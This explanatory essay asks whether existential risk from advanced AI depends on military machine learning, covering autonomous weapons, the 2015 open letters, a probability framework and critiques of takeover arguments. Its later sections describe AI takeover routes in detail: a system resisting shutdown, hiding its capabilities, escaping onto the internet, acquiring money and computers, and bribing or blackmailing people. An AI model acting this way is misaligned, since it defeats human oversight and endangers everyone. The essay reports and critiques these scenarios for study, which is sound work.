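# Whether existential risk from advanced AI depends on military applications of machine learning

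## Two concerns about AI that are often confused

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's ability to shape its own future. "Advanced" means that the AI matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including planning and research. Military AI is a separate subject that covers any use of machine learning by armed forces. Machine learning is a family of methods by which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many people worry about both subjects, and since 2015 some of them have campaigned on both. A newcomer could easily conclude that the fear of extinction is a fear of armed robots and would disappear without them.

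### Extinction and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe has two main forms, extinction and permanent disempowerment. Researchers agree that extinction counts but disagree about what else does. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, a survey chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics, Vold and Harris (2021) found definitions that also include the collapse of civilisation, a drastic and permanent loss of human potential, and suffering on an astronomical scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures an event by how many people it would affect and how badly. An existential catastrophe is extreme on both measures because it reaches all or nearly all future generations and either kills them or leaves them permanently and drastically worse off. Even nuclear war might not meet that standard. It would kill an unprecedented number of people, but the experts Vold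 and Harris cite think it is fairly unlikely to cause extinction. If it did, people would probably die out over years because of ruined land and scarce resources, rather than from the explosions.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human control over the decisions that matter most, whether or not anyone dies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, illustrates the idea with gorillas. They are still alive, but he told the Times journalist Danny Fortson that as a species they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". If AI systems seize control against people's will, this is usually called AI takeover, but people might also hand over control gradually. Either way, the loss is an existential catastrophe only if humanity can never reverse it.

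It is less obvious why an AI system would take anything from anyone. The usual explanation starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users intend. ("Pursues" describes only behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in this sense whether or not it feels anything.) Suppose a company builds a capable planner and gives it almost any goal that takes time and effort to reach. Money will help because it buys equipment and other people's work, and more computing power will help because it allows better plans. The system will also fail to reach its goal if the operators switch it off too early, so a plan that prevents shutdown beats one that does not. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008 about resources in general (space, time,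 matter and energy), and Bostrom later named the wider idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's stock example, which Vold and Harris retell, the goal is to make paperclips, and the system ends up consuming resources that people need to stay alive.

This is an argument about tendencies, and not everyone accepts it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replies that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. Writing in 2021, when most AI systems could do only one kind of task, Vold and Harris judged the danger possible but very improbable. They thought it depended on assumptions about what a future system would be motivated to do and how much power it would have to change the world.

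### What armed forces do with machine learning

Military applications of machine learning fall into five groups: weapons, target selection and decision support, nuclear warning and command, cyber operations, and logistics and planning.

Weapons attract the most attention, especially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine had documented from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, noted that the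 drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers.

The phrase "fully autonomous" in that headline is open to dispute. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, pointed out in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that people had chosen gas tanks as the type of target, picked the service station and launched the drone towards it. "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there," he said. He compared it with the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles until somebody switches on an air-defence radar and then crashes into it. On his account the capability was old, but it seemed new that the Russians had used it, that civilians had died, and that many other buyers could get the chip. States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, so cases like this one will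 keep causing the same dispute.

In target selection and decision support, software sorts intelligence or proposes targets, and people decide what to do with the result. Israel's forces have used an AI system to select targets in Gaza, an example Jacobin gives alongside the Zaporizhzhia drone. The United States began Project Maven in 2017 to identify people and objects in drone video.

Nuclear warning and command covers the sensors that detect an attack and the systems leaders would use to order one. Machine learning could matter here even if it is never used to order or carry out a launch. Vold and Harris describe how better surveillance, underwater drones and data analysis might let one state track another's missile submarines, which deter an attack only while they stay hidden. They treat this as a future possibility, and add that a false belief that a state can do it could itself be harmful.

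Cyber operations include automated searches for flaws in software and attacks that exploit them. This work is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. A program that helps a company repair its own network can also help an army break into someone else's. Logistics and planning is the least dramatic group. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell told Crowder (2017) that AI could help with logistical planning, intelligence analysis and missile defence, and that the US Defense Department had long used it in many such areas. He did not want to ban these uses, but he objected to letting a machine decide to kill.

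### How the confusion arose

Much of the early confusion between the two concerns came from films. In the Terminator series, a military computer named Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends armed robots after the survivors. The story combines loss of control with a weapons programme, and viewers have no reason to separate them. Vold and Harris complain that such films centre on a conscious machine that decides to destroy humans, when the scholarly concern requires neither consciousness nor malice.

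The Future of Life Institute observes that press articles about the dangers of AI typically show an evil-looking robot with a weapon. It says this image combines three misconceptions, namely that the worry is about consciousness, about evil, or about robots. The institute's own concern is that a competent system could pursue the wrong goal, and such a system might need only an internet connection, not a body.

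Russell has had more trouble with this confusion than most. He told Fortson that he refuses interviews until the newspaper agrees not to print a picture of the Terminator. A review of his book *Human Compatible* carried one anyway. Fortson found the rule "a tad ironic", since Russell was also behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt people down and explode in their faces. Russell's own writing could mix the two concerns. When the World Economic Forum asked him what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control, his *What if* (2015) opened with lethal autonomous weapons. He separated the concerns clearly in a Forum interview excerpted on the blog Memex, where he put weapons in the near term, "in the hands of unpleasant humans", lost jobs in the medium term, and the "real world-changing questions" further off.

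Two open letters then brought the same people into both debates within seven months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on existential risks, was involved in both. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the first letter, on research, in January after a conference in Puerto Rico. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for work to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention weapons or extinction, and LeCun signed it. But both concerns appear in the 12-page list of research priorities attached to it. One section dealt with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Other parts raised questions about autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Artificial intelligence research call*.

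News outlets turned this into a warning of doom. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) furiously attacks CNET and the BBC for running such stories without quoting anyone who had worked on the letter. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had contributed to it, told the magazine that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". The magazine then added an update because Elon Musk gave $10 million for research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The reporters had exaggerated, but some of the letter's backers did fear what the headlines described.

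The letter on weapons followed in July, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among its early signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It argued that such weapons need no rare materials, would become cheap, and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to assassinate people or kill a particular ethnic group. In each case a person does harm with a tool that works as intended, and the letter does not discuss machines that escape their makers' control. Still, *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Musk, Russell, Stephen Hawking,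 Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price as signatories, and all five had also signed the January letter.

The two concerns are easier to confuse because discussions of both use the word "control". The January research priorities defined it as the ability to correct a system after it starts to run ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). They also used the phrase "meaningful human control" for AI systems in general and, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted with approval, for weapons. In the weapons debate, the phrase refers to a person's authority over an attack, whereas in the debate on existential risk, a loss of control means that nobody can correct or stop the system any longer. A drone that chooses whom to attack but stops working when its battery runs out fails the campaigners' test without threatening the survival of the species.

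The confusion has also hurt campaigners against autonomous weapons. Russell told Crowder about a meeting at which a very senior Defense Department official assured him, "with a straight face", that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet. Russell was instead worried that a small group could launch as many of them as it could afford, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. By September 2026 the two subjects were competing for attention. Jacobin introduced its interview with Sparrow by contrasting talk of an AI apocalypse with weapons that already kill people.

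### Three routes to catastrophe

Vold and Harris divide the case that AI poses an existential risk into the control problem, an arms race and weaponization.

In the control problem, the harm is an accident that nobody wants. The argument, as Vold and Harris reconstruct it, begins with the premises that it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and that people may be unable to control such a system. A system's capability does not determine its goals (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis), so it may be both uncontrollable and at odds with human values. Almost any goal leads to subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that conflict with human interests. The argument concludes only that people *could* build a system that threatens humanity. Some critics, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, doubt the step about goals because they think a superintelligent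 system would also reason better about morality and would therefore be benevolent. Defenders answer with David Hume's point that factual knowledge alone cannot yield a moral conclusion.

An arms race is a structural danger, meaning that it arises from the situation developers and governments are in. A developer with a rival close behind has reason to skip safety work. Governments that see AI as the key to dominance may fight over it, and new ways of finding hidden submarines could destabilize nuclear deterrence.

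Weaponization is mostly misuse, though Vold and Harris also put malfunctions and autonomous weapons under this heading. They discuss a scenario from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in which armed drones somehow learn to act independently of their controllers and destroy humanity. This would be ordinary misuse if someone hacked the drones, but it would be the control problem again if the drones began to improve themselves and developed goals of their own.

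The control problem, AI races and weaponization do not divide neatly into civilian and military risks. Companies can race each other, and the safety work they skip need not involve weapons. A lone hacker who uses AI to attack power grids or satellites is a case of weaponization without an army. The control problem can also involve military systems. Vold and Harris allow that a fairly narrow system could become an existential risk if it ran something critical enough, and they give stock markets and military decision-making as examples. They devote the most space to the control problem because they think it is specific to AI, whereas many technologies can start a race or become a weapon.

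### Why the answer matters

The question is whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if armed forces use machine learning, whether military use just makes such a catastrophe more likely, or whether it has little effect on the risk.

If existential risk from AI depends on military use, governments could remove it by banning autonomous weapons and strictly limiting machine learning in nuclear command, without regulating civilian laboratories. If it does not, those measures could prevent massacres entirely without reducing the existential risk, and governments would have to regulate the companies that train the most capable systems, whoever their customers are. If military use raises the risk but isn't required for it, governments must divide money, expertise and diplomatic effort between restricting military use and regulating those companies.

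It would also be a mistake to lose interest in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons after concluding that extinction does not depend on weapons. The signatories of the July 2015 open letter based their case on assassination, ethnic killing and the spread of cheap arms, and those reasons hold either way.

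## What it means for the risk to depend on military use

Someone who says existential risk from AI depends on military use could mean one of four things. Military use could be necessary, so that an existential catastrophe cannot happen without it. It could be sufficient, so that it leads to catastrophe by itself. It could be a risk factor, which makes catastrophe more likely. Or it could be one route to catastrophe among several.

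All four claims also come up in medicine. Smoking is not necessary for lung cancer, because some people who never smoked get it, and it is not sufficient, because many smokers never do. It is still a risk factor, and one cause alongside others such as asbestos. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Tse (2018) compared great power conflict to tobacco. He thought it could lead to extinction in many ways, for example through nuclear winter followed by mass starvation.

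### What would refute each claim

The claim that existential risk depends on military use is false if an existential catastrophe could happen while no armed force uses machine learning. A counterexample has to cover the whole path, from the first failure to the permanent result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides a typical catastrophe into stages: a hazardous process begins, it has effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to recover. For disempowerment, the paper describes a slower sequence, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back. Each transition needs its own evidence. An AI system that shut down a country's power grid would do terrible damage, but it would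 not refute the claim unless the damage became worldwide and permanent.

The risk as a whole depends on military use only if every scenario requires it, so showing that one scenario does is not enough. Vold and Harris ask how far AI can play a "sine qua non role" in catastrophes, meaning that they would not happen without it. The same question applies to military use. Hinton's scenario of armed drones that escape their controllers requires military use, but other scenarios may not.

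Armed forces have used machine learning for years without causing an existential catastrophe, so the simplest version of the claim that military use is sufficient for one is false. Someone could reply that the catastrophe will come eventually, but they would have to explain why software that plans deliveries of spare parts must lead to it.

The claim that military use is a risk factor would be false if the catastrophe were at least as likely without it. This could be the case even if armies used AI in some dangerous ways. For example, if military cyber defences stopped rogue systems more often than military weapons helped them, military use would lower the risk overall.

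The claim that military use is one of several routes to existential risk would be false if no plausible route ran through armed forces, or if all of them did. Researchers usually list several kinds of route. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber attacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. In Chin's basic model of the first risk, a malicious person uses a capable AI model to help make a dangerous agent and then releases it, and no army takes part. However, Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill several million people or severely disrupt the global order. Existential risks are a subset of these, so the list alone does not show that existential risk can arise without military use.

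Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* builds on a survey that asked researchers which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely. In the median answers, about 40% of the probability went to war, other misuse, and scenarios the survey had not listed. The other options were three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The respondents had little confidence in their answers, so the survey is better evidence that they saw several routes to catastrophe than of how likely each one is. Martin considers war the biggest threat in the report, but the report excludes AI takeover, so this ranking cannot show that the military route is the main one.

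Military use can be a route to catastrophe without being a risk factor. Suppose a misaligned system could carry out its plan with an army's drones or with a delivery company's, and would use the army's because they are slightly faster. If the army had no drones, the system would use the company's and the result would be the same. Military use can also raise the risk of a catastrophe that involves no military systems. For instance, fear of a rival state's army might lead a company to skip safety tests on its own system, which might then cause the catastrophe.

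### The claims as probabilities

Let X be an existential catastrophe from advanced AI this century, and let M be the use of machine learning by armed forces during that time. The total risk is then

P(X) = P(X|M)P(M) + P(X|not M)P(not M)

where P(X|M) is the probability of the catastrophe given that there is military use. In words, the total risk is an average of the risk with military use and the risk without it, each weighted by how likely that situation is.

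If military use is necessary, X never happens without M, so P(X|not M) is zero. The second term of the sum is then zero, and all of the risk comes from worlds with military use. If military use is sufficient, P(X|M) = 1. Military use raises the risk if P(X|M) is greater than P(X|not M). Each of these conditional probabilities already combines every route to X, so the formula has no separate term for routes.

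Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% with military use and 7% without it. Military use then adds three percentage points, which is 30% of the risk. The risk does not require military use, because 7% would remain without it. If there were a 90% chance of military use, the total risk would be 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1, or 9.7%. Armed forces already use machine learning, so the probability of military use is practically 1 and the total would be about 10%.

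The strict test for necessity can give too much weight to a tiny non-military risk. Suppose existential risk from AI were 10% with military use and 0.1% without it. Military use would not be necessary for the risk, but abolishing it would remove 99% of the risk. A government would then have good reason to treat existential risk from AI as a military problem. So anyone who denies that military use is necessary should still say roughly how large they think the non-military risk is.

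The formula can also mislead people about what a ban would achieve, because worlds without military AI might differ from ours in other ways. Suppose that hostile governments always use military AI, friendly governments never do, and hostility alone determines the risk, which is 10% among hostile governments and 7% among friendly ones. The risk would then be three percentage points higher where military AI is used. But a ban that left hostile governments just as hostile would leave their risk at 10%. To find out what military use contributes, one has to compare worlds that differ only in military use and its consequences.

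### Ord's definition of a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term "existential risk factor" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, citing page 179 of the book, defines it as "a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe". A factor that lowers the probability is called an existential security factor. Military cyber defences that stopped rogue systems would be an example.

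In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained that one can measure a risk factor by imagining it removed and asking how much existential risk would be left. His example was war between great powers. He guessed that if everyone could be certain that no such war would happen, about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear, partly because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk from all causes at one in six, so a tenth of it is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

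This is not an estimate for military AI, because great powers could fight without machine learning and armies use machine learning in peacetime. But the button is still useful because it removes one thing and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, which avoids the confusion between hostile and friendly governments.

Ord also pointed out that risk factors overlap, so their contributions need not add up to the total. Suppose that removing military use alone would lower the risk from 10% to 7%, and that removing commercial races alone would lower it to 6%. Removing both might lower it only to 5%, a reduction of five points rather than seven, because some catastrophes require both factors and removing either would prevent them. So evidence that companies are responsible for most of the risk would not prove that armed forces contribute little.

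A small proportional increase in a large risk can matter more than a large proportional increase in a small one. In the interview, Ord discussed his estimates that natural pandemics have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction over the next century and that engineered pandemics have about a one in 30 chance. Making the natural risk ten times larger would add less than 0.1 percentage points, while raising the engineered risk by a tenth would add about 0.3. So if the risk from advanced AI is already large, military use could matter even if it raised that risk only slightly.

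Ord thought the idea of a risk factor was useful but dangerous. Nearly everything that matters to a society has some effect on existential risk, so people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Similarly, it is easy to argue that military use has some effect on the risk, but much harder to say whether the effect is large.

The numbers are guesses. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in an exercise to find flaws in Ord's book, praises his treatment of risk factors but finds no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. The four could not agree on whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. Vold and Harris choose not to assign probabilities, because an existential catastrophe would be unprecedented and nobody can test claims about it against past cases. Unreliable probabilities are a serious problem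 for anyone measuring the difference between 10% and 7%. They matter less for necessity, because one can argue that a probability is above zero without knowing what it is.

### Three thought experiments

First, suppose every government signs a ban on autonomous weapons and none breaks it. Drones that choose their own targets disappear, and so does Hinton's scenario. Armed forces can still use machine learning to propose targets, watch for missile launches, break into networks and plan supplies, as long as people make the decision to attack. Companies continue to train advanced AI. If an existential catastrophe is still possible under the ban, then autonomous weapons are not necessary for it. But other military uses might be necessary. For example, a machine learning system could give a false warning of a missile attack that leads a president to launch nuclear weapons. This would not break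 the ban, because a person gave the order.

If the ban extended to every military use of AI, including the software that schedules truck repairs, M would be false and the remaining risk would be exactly P(X|not M). The armed forces would keep their missiles, warheads and ordinary computers, and companies would still sell advanced AI to banks, hospitals, laboratories and anyone else outside the armed forces. To defend necessity, someone would have to show that none of this civilian AI could ever cause an existential catastrophe, whether through accident, misuse, or people slowly handing over their decisions to it.

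One has to imagine that this ban simply takes effect, as if someone had pressed Ord's button. Real governments would give up all military AI only if they trusted each other a great deal and had inspectors who could tell military software from civilian software. That trust might reduce the risk even if the ban itself did nothing.

The final case is a world with no weapons at all. It removes the arsenals that the ban on military AI leaves in place, so it tests whether the risk depends on those arsenals. Suppose a company's AI system breaks into a nuclear command network and launches the missiles. If no armed force has used machine learning, this catastrophe refutes the claim that military use is necessary. It does not refute the claim that the risk depends on existing arsenals, because it could not happen in a world without weapons.

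Suppose the risk is 10% today, 7% if armed forces give up machine learning but keep their weapons, and zero if there are no weapons. The catastrophe would then require existing weapons but not military use of machine learning. Banning military AI would leave seven percentage points of risk, which a government could remove only by getting rid of its weapons or securing them better. So even if AI could never kill everyone without missiles, it would not follow that the risk depends on military use of machine learning.

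A world without weapons would still have factories and laboratories that could make them. Imagining such a world therefore tests only whether the risk depends on the weapons that exist now. To test whether it depends on weapons of any kind, one would also have to suppose that neither people nor AI systems could ever make new ones.

### Hard cases

Whether a case is a military application depends on who is using the AI and for whom. Whether that use made any difference to the catastrophe is a separate question, and the answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

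Suppose a commercial model breaks into a military network. This case is hard to classify because the model belongs to a company but does its damage through an army's equipment. It is not a military application, since nobody is using the model for an armed force. A catastrophe that began this way might still depend on existing arsenals, as the launch of nuclear missiles does in the thought experiment. If the network controls a fleet of drones that already run on machine learning, and the model redirects them, then military use is part of how the damage happens. The question is then whether the model could have done as much damage without the drones.

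A pathogen ordered from a civilian laboratory is hard to classify for a different reason. A disease released to kill people is a weapon, and many people think of weapons as military. But if a terrorist designs it with a commercial AI model and a civilian laboratory makes it, no armed force is involved. The same order would be a military application if it came from an army's secret weapons programme. The laboratory might not be able to tell the two orders apart, so the classification could depend on facts that nobody learns until later, if at all. Martin similarly classifies by context, counting extinction caused by AI-driven weapons as "war" if it happens in a war and as "decay" otherwise.

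A chatbot licensed to a defence ministry is a military application even if officials use it only to summarise emails. Suppose the same chatbot is misaligned, has millions of civilian users, and eventually causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe might have happened in the same way if the ministry had never bought a licence. The useful test is whether cancelling the contract would have prevented it. Cancelling might have done so if the ministry had connected the chatbot to secret networks or weapons that no civilian customer could offer, but would probably have changed nothing if officials had used it only for their emails. Martin suggests looking at military customers in a similar way, by asking whether their use of AI is especially dangerous, either as a risk in itself or as a risk factor.

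The most difficult case is a misaligned system that designs weapons for itself and arranges for a factory to build them. This is not a military application, because no armed force has used machine learning, although the result might look exactly like a war between armed machines and people. The case would therefore refute the claim that military use is necessary. Someone could object that anything with an army of drones is an armed force. On that wider definition, every violent AI takeover would count as military, so military use would be necessary for them by definition. A government could then give up every military use of AI and still not prevent such a takeover.

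## The argument that a capable system needs no weapons

Of the possible paths to catastrophe without military use, the one that writers describe most often is a takeover by an AI system that starts with little more than an internet connection. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Money, persuasion, knowledge and access to computers can give someone power over other people.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system could acquire these things online.
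3. The system could turn them into physical power by using people and machines.
4. Humans might not stop it in time.

If all four are true, such a system could take control from humanity without an army's weapons or software.

In this argument, the system starts without weapons, but in several versions it later builds or steals them. Whether it would need force at the end is a separate question. The argument also assumes that the system seeks power, which misalignment and instrumental convergence are supposed to explain.

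Each premise is easy to accept in a weak form. A chatbot that earned a hundred dollars and paid a stranger to post a parcel would satisfy the first three. The premises are much harder to defend for a takeover, which would require enough money, allies and machines to overcome everyone who objects.

### Power without force

The Future of Life Institute defends the first premise with an analogy. People control tigers because people are smarter, even though tigers are stronger, so people might lose control to something smarter than themselves. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, doubted that power increases so reliably with intelligence. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable growth in power. He also asked whether a superintelligence among humans might be more like an elephant among mice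 than a human among mice, which was Bostrom's comparison.

*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, quotes the objection that humans became vastly more capable over the last 20,000 years because they accumulated culture and technology, while their intelligence hardly changed. One participant in the discussion made a similar argument. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone brings power, but an AI system that has learned from human writing would not need 20,000 years to catch up.

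Money has a different weakness, since it works only while other people honour it. Another participant predicted that if a single AI trader dominated the markets, the world would shut down electronic trading and make buyers sign paperwork in person. An AI system's fortune would therefore give it power mainly while nobody able to confiscate the money knew who controlled it. People clearly can gain power without force, but a system that relied on money would also need secrecy or powerful allies.

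### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's *Cognitive Superpowers* (2014), a chapter of *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known account of how an AI system could acquire the means to take over. It lists six abilities that would matter. Intelligence amplification means improving AI systems, including itself. Strategizing means planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition. Social manipulation would win the system human supporters, and might persuade its keepers to let it out of an isolated computer. Hacking would let it steal money and computing power, and take control of infrastructure or military robots. Technology research could produce new weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would earn money to buy influence.

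Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Researchers can measure how well today's systems persuade people or break into computers, but a system could beat every individual expert on these tests and still fall far short of that standard. A system would not need all six superpowers at the start, because one that excelled at AI research could develop the others itself. One that excelled only at strategy could plan how to get human scientists to improve it.

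His takeover story has four phases. First, scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. Second, it becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and its abilities then rise very quickly. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become, getting onto the internet by persuasion or hacking, and earning or stealing money for more computers. Fourth, it acts openly. It might kill everyone with a weapon of its own design, or gain control by manipulating politics and markets or by hacking existing weapons. If it were sure that nobody could interfere, it might simply cover the Earth with factories and power stations until nothing could live there.

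Armies play very little part in Bostrom's scenario. He lists military drones among developments that might help a future AI system, alongside cloud computing, electronic payments and automated laboratories, but doubts that any of them would make a difference, because a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands." It would need some way to act on the physical world, but one cooperative person would probably be enough to get it through the secret phase.

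The conclusion depends on Bostrom's assumptions that the system has no rivals of similar ability, that it improves itself explosively, and that nobody has arranged effective safety measures in advance. He also warns readers against taking the details seriously, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. That may well be true, but it makes the story hard to test, because a critic can find a flaw in every plan he describes without refuting his claim that a better one exists. The real dispute is over whether any system will ever have abilities greater than everyone else's combined, since one that did could be expected to overcome all opposition.

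### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that even AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

A great many copies of an AI system could run at once because training the system takes far more computing power than running it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in *Train once, deploy many* that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. So a company that has trained a human-level system already has the hardware to run many copies of it.

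Karnofsky measured computing power in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs. He assumed that it would take 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy of it. The computing power used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is enough to run one copy for roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky wrote that this many copies would be over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thought the number could then grow into the billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running themselves more cheaply.

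Both inputs are loosely based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used "biological anchors" such as the computing power of the human brain to estimate what human-level AI would need. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an arrival date of around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, but noted that her central assumptions together would give more copies because they also imply a larger training run. He also assumed that there would be one system, that it could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and that its owner would use all the training hardware to run it.

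The number of copies depends heavily on these inputs. If each copy took 10^15 FLOP per second and nothing else changed, there would be 30 million copies. If a training run of only 10^27 FLOP were enough, there would be 300,000. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* argues that if human-level AI arrives early, after a smaller training run, its developer can run fewer copies on the same machines, though most of the world's other computers would still be available to run more. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, estimates that the training run he assumed would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing would have to become much cheaper before anyone could afford such a run.

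*Counting AGIs* notes that few people have published estimates of this kind. One, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, uses data from 2025 and arrives at about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output would match that of some 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not achieve as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks that took people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get 7 million.

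These 7 million workers match people only on tasks that GPT-5 could already do, whereas Karnofsky's copies can do everything a remote worker can. A fairer comparison would use his method for both. OpenAI was using about 10^25 FLOP a day to run its models, which would support about 1.2 million copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second each. If a copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, a common guess for the human brain, the number is only about 100,000. His method therefore gives a much smaller population for 2025 than he expected for 2036. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025.

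Dean (2025) expected still faster progress in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. He forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If faster thinking could fully substitute for more thinkers, these copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Dean warned that this part of his forecast depends heavily on the rapid progress the scenario assumes.

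The comparison with the US armed forces is slightly misleading because it compares the number of soldiers with the number of AIs doing skilled office work, and the AIs have no bodies. Karnofsky responds by imagining an enormous and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them. How much they should worry depends on what that population could do on Earth.

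### From money and knowledge to physical power

The simplest way for a system to get things done is to pay someone. The Future of Life Institute argues that even if robots were physically impossible, a superintelligent and very rich system could pay or manipulate many people to do its bidding unknowingly. A person hired online to rent a warehouse or collect a parcel has no particular reason to ask whether the customer is human.

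The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea to an extreme in a scenario that Bostrom retells. A superintelligence works out how to design proteins with chosen functions and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better machines until the system can manufacture almost anything. Finding a gullible helper would be easy, since fraudsters do it every day, but making the molecular machine would be hard because nobody has built one like it.

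In a later scenario by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, people hand power to the system themselves. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that releases a contagious and apparently mild virus, which goes on to cause hundreds of rare cancers. Humanity then turns to the superintelligence for cures. The system needs a pathogen but no army, and it gains influence because people need its knowledge.

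Karnofsky describes a less exotic path, in which AI systems recruit human allies through bribery, threats or promises, and the allies rent servers and buy property for them. This gives the systems an "AI headquarters" where they can operate without anyone switching them off, make more money, and eventually build factories, robots and weapons. He expects that by default much of this will be unnecessary, because AI will be so profitable that companies and governments will use it throughout the economy. It may then operate large numbers of robots, military drones and aircraft. Systems that already controlled military equipment could defend a headquarters fairly easily.

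On Karnofsky's account, military use makes an AI takeover easier but is not necessary for one. He thinks the situation could in many ways be worse if people kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, because a single escaped system could copy itself with little competition for server space. He does not estimate how much longer a takeover would take if the systems had to begin with rented warehouses. This matters a good deal because delay gives people more time to notice.

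*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* gives reasons to expect long delays before an invention becomes a product. Somebody must test and revise the design, find the parts, manufacture the product, satisfy regulators and persuade customers to buy it. Hundreds of millions of digital researchers would speed up the design work but would not shorten a clinical trial. Meanwhile, the developer's lead over its competitors might last between six months and two years. The critique does not reject Karnofsky's conclusion. It finds an AI takeover plausible, allows that a company could borrow against inventions it has not yet turned into products, and doubts that a takeover needs so many copies.

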